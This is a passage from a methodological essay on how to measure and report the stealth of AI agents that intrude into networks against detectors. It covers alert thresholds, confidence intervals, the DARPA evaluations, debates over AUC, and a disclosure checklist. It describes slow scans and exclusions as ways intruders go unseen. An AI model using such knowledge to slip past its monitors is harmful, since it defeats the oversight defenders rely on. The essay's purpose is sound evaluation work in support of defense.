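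An empty network can also bias the stealth score. An agent told to blend in with normal traffic can't do so if there isn't any, and a defender with few false alarms to examine can give the intruder more attention. Both make the intruder look less stealthy than it would on a busy network. But employees sometimes notice intruders that the tools miss, as happened at NCSA. A test without users excludes such detections, which makes the intruder look more stealthy.

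Simulated employees, like those Nyberg and colleagues added to their range, would supply some of the missing activity. Control runs without an attacker would then show how many false alarms each setting raises. That count would only be as realistic as the simulated work, which can easily omit rare events such as software upgrades.

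## Reporting stealth at one setting or across a range

An evaluator who has recorded an intrusion can score it at many detector settings and must choose which scores to publish. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, each break into the same network 20 times. The evaluator replays the recordings against one detector at three thresholds, which produce 1, 10 and 100 false alarms a day. At each threshold, the evaluator counts the runs in which the detector never alerted on the agent.

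| False alarms a day | A undetected | B undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 100 | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Intruder A looks stealthier than intruder B at 1 false alarm a day, the two tie at 10, and B looks stealthier at 100. A result at only the default setting is easy to understand and is enough for a defender who uses that setting, but other readers have to guess whether it applies to them.

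Publishing all three rows shows the reversal but not what happens between those settings. A stricter threshold never catches fewer runs, so at 5 false alarms a day A's undetected share must be between 60% and 90% and B's between 60% and 70%, and either agent could be stealthier. Fixed rules have no continuous threshold, so an evaluator using them may be able to report only a few named settings.

A full curve plots the share of runs that go undetected at every threshold against the number of false alarms a day. The detector catches a run once the threshold falls to the highest score in that run, so with 40 runs, either agent's curve can change at 40 thresholds at most. Readers can see where the curves cross and look up the result for their own alert budget. Showing how soon the first alert came requires a separate curve.

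The shortest way to report stealth is with a single summary number. Averaged over the three settings, A goes undetected in 55% of runs and B in 58%. A reader would conclude that the agents are about equally stealthy, although their undetected rates differ by 20 percentage points at one end of the range and 30 at the other.

### What 20 runs can show

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often an agent would go undetected. If the observed share is p̂ in n runs, Wilson's method gives the 95% interval

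$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share. The last column of the table combines the two agents' intervals into one interval for the difference between their shares.

| False alarms a day | A undetected | B undetected | A minus B, in points |
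|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% (70 to 97) | 70% (48 to 85) | +20 (−5 to +43) |
| 10 | 60% (39 to 78) | 60% (39 to 78) | 0 (−28 to +28) |
| 100 | 15% (5 to 36) | 45% (26 to 66) | −30 (−53 to −2) |

A's lead at 1 false alarm a day could easily be chance. B's lead at 100 a day is borderline, because the interval just excludes zero but Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method, gives p = 0.08.

The evidence that the gap changes with the setting is much stronger. Each run appears in all three rows, and if the detector misses a run at 100 false alarms a day, it must also miss it at 10 and at 1. The counts therefore determine what happened to every run.

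| Setting at which the detector first catches the run | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm a day | 2 runs | 6 runs |
| 10 | 6 runs | 2 runs |
| 100 | 9 runs | 3 runs |
| Never | 3 runs | 9 runs |

Moving from 1 to 100 false alarms a day exposes 15 of A's runs and 5 of B's, which shifts the gap by 50 points in B's favour. The same exact test gives p = 0.004 for this difference. The data are good evidence that A loses more stealth than B under a stricter setting, but weaker evidence about which agent is stealthier at either end of the range.

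An evaluator can use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for a result that combines several settings. The evaluator draws 20 of A's runs at random with replacement, does the same for B, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the recalculated results. Each draw has to take a whole run, with its results at all three settings, because those results are not independent.

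Resampling runs separately at each setting can make the interval too wide or too narrow. For the 50-point shift, it gives a margin of about ±36 points, compared with about ±27 when whole runs are resampled. For B's average of 58%, it gives only ±12 points instead of about ±19, because it counts 20 runs as 60. When Moon and colleagues compare two ways of choosing a checkpoint for trained detectors, they likewise calculate the difference within each model and then resample whole models.

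The false-alarm rates are estimates too. If the evaluator has ten days of ordinary activity, the threshold for 1 false alarm a day is based on ten false alarms. If these occur independently, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 a day. Resampling the intrusions doesn't account for this uncertainty, and the evaluator would need more ordinary activity, rather than more intrusion runs, to reduce it.

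### The DARPA evaluations

Evaluators faced the same choice in the late 1990s, when DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare research detectors on a simulated Air Force base. In the 1998 round, which Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, six research groups received seven weeks of labelled data for tuning, then two weeks of unlabelled data containing 120 attacks. They returned a score for each network connection, with higher scores indicating greater certainty of an attack.

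The evaluators sorted the connections by score, moved a threshold down the list, and plotted the percentage of attacks detected against false alarms a day. The false-alarm axis ran from 1 a day, which they thought one administrator could easily handle, to 500, which they considered unacceptable. The best system detected about 75% of the attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. The next detected 64% with 20 a day, and the third detected 45% with 46. Using bootstrap sampling, the evaluators estimated that two standard deviations in the detection rate were 12 to 18 percentage points, so the gap between the first two systems could be due to chance.

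These curves mixed two ways of scoring stealth. A break-in counted as detected if the detector flagged even one of its connections. Scans and attacks that overload a service were scored by the fraction of their packets that the detector flagged. A scan that set off a single alert could therefore look almost perfectly stealthy, even though one alert was enough for a break-in to count as detected.

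The 1998 attacks included deliberately stealthy versions, such as scans that tried one port every two and a half minutes. At 10 false alarms a day, the detectors found stealthy and ordinary attacks at rates that didn't differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the disguises failed, and some of them did work. About a quarter of the attacks in which a user seized administrator rights were stealthy, as were about a tenth of the scans. If the test data had the same proportions, they contained only about a dozen stealthy attacks.

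In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) reported less of the curve, giving each detector's best detection rate at or below 10 false alarms a day. Almost all the detectors reached their highest rate within that limit, and most curves were flat beyond it, so this was a reasonable way to shorten the results.

But flat curves can be misleading, because the evaluators could vary only the threshold on the scores that participants returned, not the thresholds inside the detectors' rules. Detectors missed slow scans because their rules alerted only on faster ones. An attack that a rule never matches has no score, so lowering the threshold on scores can't reveal it. According to Lippmann and colleagues, changing the thresholds in the rules would have caught the slow scans but also caused more false alarms. To measure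 that trade-off, the participants would have had to run their detectors again.

Stealth in 1999 also depended on the data source. Detectors that read only network traffic were much worse at detecting stealthy attempts to gain administrator rights than undisguised ones. Detectors that read the audit logs of a Solaris machine found such attempts on that machine accurately. An evaluator could not have discovered this difference by changing the settings of a network detector.

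### McHugh's critique

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh objected at length to plotting detection against false alarms per day. Unlike an ordinary ROC curve, which uses rates, such a curve depends on how busy the network is, so changing only the timestamps in the test data could make a detector look better or worse. McHugh considered the test traffic unrealistically light and expected ten to a hundred times as many daily false alarms on faster networks.

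In 1998 the test network had about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so 10 false alarms a day meant alerting on 0.015% of them. At the same rate, a network with a hundred times the traffic would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, well above the level that the evaluators called almost unusable. But rates depend on the unit counted, and McHugh pointed out that DARPA hadn't specified the unit for its target of 0.1%. If the unit were sessions, the target would allow about 66 false alarms a day on the test network.

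Analysts have limited hours each day, so the daily axis is still worth keeping. McHugh accepts workload figures if the evaluator states the assumptions behind them, and suggests total alerts or hours of work as alternatives. An evaluator can answer most of the objection by publishing the daily number of ordinary events beside the curve. Readers can then calculate the rate per event and estimate the daily number of alerts for their own network, if their ordinary activity resembles the test's.

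McHugh also objected to drawing curves for detectors that have no range of settings. Most participants in 1998 returned only 0 or 1, which gives one point, and the lines drawn from that point to the corners of the plot describe settings that nobody had tested. Before the 1999 round, the organisers asked for graded scores. One suggestion was that a detector looking for a four-step pattern could report 0.25 after the first step and 0.5 after the second. McHugh replied that matching half a pattern is not the same as being 50% sure of an attack. For rules like these, plotting a separate point for each real setting is more accurate than drawing a smooth curve.

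Another criticism was that such curves favour detectors that their developers can tune to a known mix of attacks and ordinary traffic. The right tuning may be impossible to find on a real network, as with thresholds fitted to test labels.

### Averaging over settings

Statisticians have a related dispute about the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a popular summary of performance across all thresholds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack event scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) warned that AUC can mislead when curves cross and also raised a more fundamental objection to it.

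Let π be the share of events that belong to attacks, c the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a missed attack event. At threshold t, with false-positive rate F(t) and miss rate M(t), the average cost per event is

$$Q(t,c)=c\,(1-\pi)\,F(t)+(1-c)\,\pi\,M(t)$$

Each value of c has a threshold that minimises the expected loss. Someone who doesn't know c can average the minimum loss over many values of c, but must choose how to weight them. Hand showed that AUC corresponds to an average whose weights come from the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by AUC therefore uses a different trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks for each, although the organisation choosing between them has only one. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

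Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector. The original default weights were highest where a missed intrusion and a false alarm are equally serious, which is a poor assumption for intrusions. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes an asymmetric default for problems in which one class is much rarer. It also repeats Hand's advice to report H twice, once with the researcher's own weights and once with standard ones.

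Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on everyone choosing the cheapest threshold, which they consider too optimistic. Suppose instead that someone sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen event, and that all values of c are equally likely. With the cost scaled so that the two errors cost 1 on average, the expected cost is

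$$L=2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})+\frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

This falls linearly as AUC rises, and the weights on c are the same for every detector. Flach and colleagues recommend the area under a cost curve for people who want to consider only the thresholds that minimize loss. The curve plots the lowest achievable loss against the relative importance of the two types of error.

Their argument shows that AUC can be a consistent measure, but not that it is suitable for measuring stealth. Almost every logged event is benign, so a threshold set at the score of a random event would, about half the time, raise alerts on more than half of ordinary activity, and nobody runs a detector that way. On a network with a million benign events a day, settings that produce up to 100 false alarms a day cover only 0.01% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. If one detector caught every attack event within that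 range and another caught none, their AUCs might still differ by only 0.0001.

Guerra and colleagues likewise point out that a provenance detector's AUC can stay high even when its precision at useful settings is poor. They rely mainly on average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and also report results at the chosen threshold.

Measures designed for security can also rank detectors differently than a count of the attacks found among a fixed number of top-scoring items. In the study by Moon and colleagues, Kairos had a higher mean attack detection precision than Orthrus on the CLEARSCOPE recording, 0.154 against 0.120, though their intervals overlapped. But all ten trained copies of Orthrus included every attack in their 100 highest-scoring items, while only four of the five copies of Kairos did.

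A compromise is to average only over settings that someone might use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a complaint from medicine that the Brier score, another common summary, gives weight to thresholds no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues derive a version that averages over a limited interval, such as risk thresholds from 5% to 20% for a biopsy. Their formula covers decisions that don't compete for a fixed number of places, so it doesn't apply directly to an alert budget. For a known budget, they recommend precision or recall at that budget.

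Even an average over a sensible range requires weights. In the invented test, A has the higher average if the setting with 1 false alarm a day gets more than one and a half times the weight of the setting with 100; otherwise B's average is equal or higher. The scale of the axis can also weight the settings implicitly. Joining the three points with straight lines and averaging from 1 to 100 gives 41% for A and 54% for B on a linear axis, where most of the length lies above 10. On a logarithmic axis, the averages are 56% and 59%.

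### When one agent is stealthier than another

A general claim that A is stealthier than B is justified if A does better at every setting in a range that the evaluator declared before seeing the results. A claim about a particular defender is justified if A does better at the setting that defender uses, even if B does better at other settings. In both cases, the difference must be larger than chance would easily produce.

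In the invented test, the agents' order reverses between 1 and 100 false alarms a day, so A is not stealthier across the range. A defender who allows 1 false alarm a day would have some reason to think A is stealthier at that setting, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the test doesn't support that claim either. If the true rates were 90% and 70%, each agent would need about 62 runs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

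Requiring a significant lead at every setting is strict enough that the evaluator doesn't need to correct for testing several settings. If a significant lead at any one setting is enough, the evaluator does need to correct, because with three settings and a 5% error rate at each, the chance of at least one false finding can be as high as 15%.

The claim should also name the detector and its data sources. Testing a network detector across a range of thresholds can't support a claim about host logs, as the Solaris results illustrate. In 1999, no detector caught any instance of 10 of the 58 attack types, whatever its false-alarm rate. Those attacks were stealthy at every setting the participants submitted, but the result doesn't cover rules that nobody ran.

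### Objections to reporting a range

Testing more settings often takes little extra work. If the scores are already on file, an evaluator can recount the alerts without rerunning anything. Processing the events again can also be quick. Canale ran the replays on a laptop, where tuned graph fusion handled about 95,000 events a second on one core, fast enough to read the simulated company's whole day in under five seconds. The extra work is a bigger obstacle when a language model reviews the alerts, since Canale measured between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alert. It is biggest when defenders respond during the exercise, because each setting then needs its own live runs. In that case, two or three settings are a reasonable compromise.

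An evaluator should leave out extreme settings because they are irrelevant to most defenders. The limits depend on how many alerts the evaluation's intended readers can handle. The 1998 evaluators thought that hundreds of false alarms a day would make a system almost unusable, but a team with software that closes most alerts automatically might cope with far more.

People who have to buy a product or approve a model often want one number. For a defender whose setting is known, that number can be the result at that setting. For a mixed audience, the highest undetected share within the range is more useful than an average because it shows how badly defenders could do without leaving that range. In the invented test, this is 90% for A and 70% for B, both at the most lenient setting. This number should appear beside the curve because it doesn't show that B goes undetected more often than A at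 stricter settings.

A harder problem is that the evaluator can choose a flattering range. At the tested settings, A is never behind B between 1 and 10 false alarms a day, and B is never behind A between 10 and 100. Declaring the range in advance prevents the evaluator from fitting it to the results, but not from choosing one that an earlier test showed to be favourable. Publishing the scores lets others extend the range. Moon and colleagues declared budgets of 10, 100 and 1,000 items beforehand, but they state that they chose their comparison of Kairos and Orthrus only after seeing results. Readers can therefore treat that comparison as a lead to check rather than a planned test.

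Detailed results might also help attackers, since a list of exclusions shows which activity a defender chooses to ignore. The risk is small for a laboratory that runs public rules on an artificial network, so it can publish everything. A company testing its own network has good reason to withhold its exclusions. It could publish the curve, show a trusted reviewer the rest, and release a cryptographic hash of the configuration so the reviewer can later confirm that nobody changed it.

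The drawback of keeping part of a stealth test secret is that readers have to trust the evaluator, as Lincoln Laboratory's readers had to. McHugh criticised the laboratory for publishing too little about how it had validated its data, and argued that the public record of an experiment should contain enough for others to repeat it.

### A minimum disclosure list

A reader who wants to compare a stealth score with another one, or recalculate it, needs at least the following.

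- Rule versions: the exact revision of every rule set, and which rules were active.
- Exclusions: all of them, including those in separate filter files, or at least their number and purpose if the text is confidential.
- Thresholds: their values, who chose them and on what data, along with any severity cut-offs, grouping of alerts and limits on repeated alerts.
- Background activity: how many ordinary events the network logged each day, what produced them and for how long.
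- False alarms a day at each reported setting, with the number of days behind the estimate.
- Event-level results: for each recorded event, its time, its score or the rules it matched, and whether the intruder caused it.

The last item is the most useful, because it lets readers calculate other stealth scores and try other thresholds. They still need the exclusions, though. An event that a rule ignored looks the same in the results as one that no rule covered, so readers can't tell from the results alone whether the intruder would have triggered an alert on a network without that exclusion.

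Moon and colleagues propose a similar list for studies of provenance detectors. Its name, STRICT, comes from the initials of its six requirements.

| STRICT requirement | What it asks of a detector study | Counterpart in a stealth report |
|---|---|---|
| Strict labels | Count an alert as correct only if the item it flags has an attack label | Event-level results and the rule for matching alerts to the intruder |
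| Top-B budgets | Give results for numbers of alerts declared in advance | False alarms a day at each setting |
| Replicated members | Train several copies of the detector and report the spread | Run the intrusion several times and report the spread |
| Independent selection | Choose models and thresholds without the test's attack labels | The origin of each threshold |
| Chronological splits | Train on earlier data than the test | Dates of the recordings and the rules |
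| Transparent scores | Release scores, labels and configuration | Event-level results, rule versions and exclusions |

STRICT measures how much a result changes when researchers retrain the detector, but a stealth test also has to measure how much the result changes when the intruder tries again. If an evaluator tests 20 runs against five trained copies of a detector, the 100 results are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample both runs and copies.

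The minimum list does not include repeated runs or dates, but researchers need repeated runs to compare intruders and dates to support a claim about how a detector would have performed at the time. STRICT has no separate item for exclusions or for the amount of ordinary activity, though researchers following it should state which items they scored and over what period.

Its budgets also select the highest-scoring items over the whole test rather than each day, and Moon and colleagues warn that dividing by the number of days doesn't turn the result into a daily queue. They also ask researchers to report the effect of tied scores. For one version of Velox on a THEIA recording, an analyst working down the ranking would have reached every attack after an average of 24 items or 46,639, depending only on the order of the ties. A stealth report based on a ranking needs the same information, since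 the intruder could look careless or nearly invisible with identical scores.

Moon and colleagues grade each of the six requirements separately, as satisfied, violated, partial, not established or not applicable, and don't combine the grades into a total. A procedure that a paper doesn't report counts as not established. They grade their own study "partial" for independent selection, chronological splits and transparent scores, because they inherited some settings of unknown origin, one of their recordings is out of order and they released only some of the data behind their thresholds. The same grades would suit stealth tests. If a test publishes its event-level results but not its exclusions, readers can check the alert counts for that network but have no basis for comparing them with counts from another.
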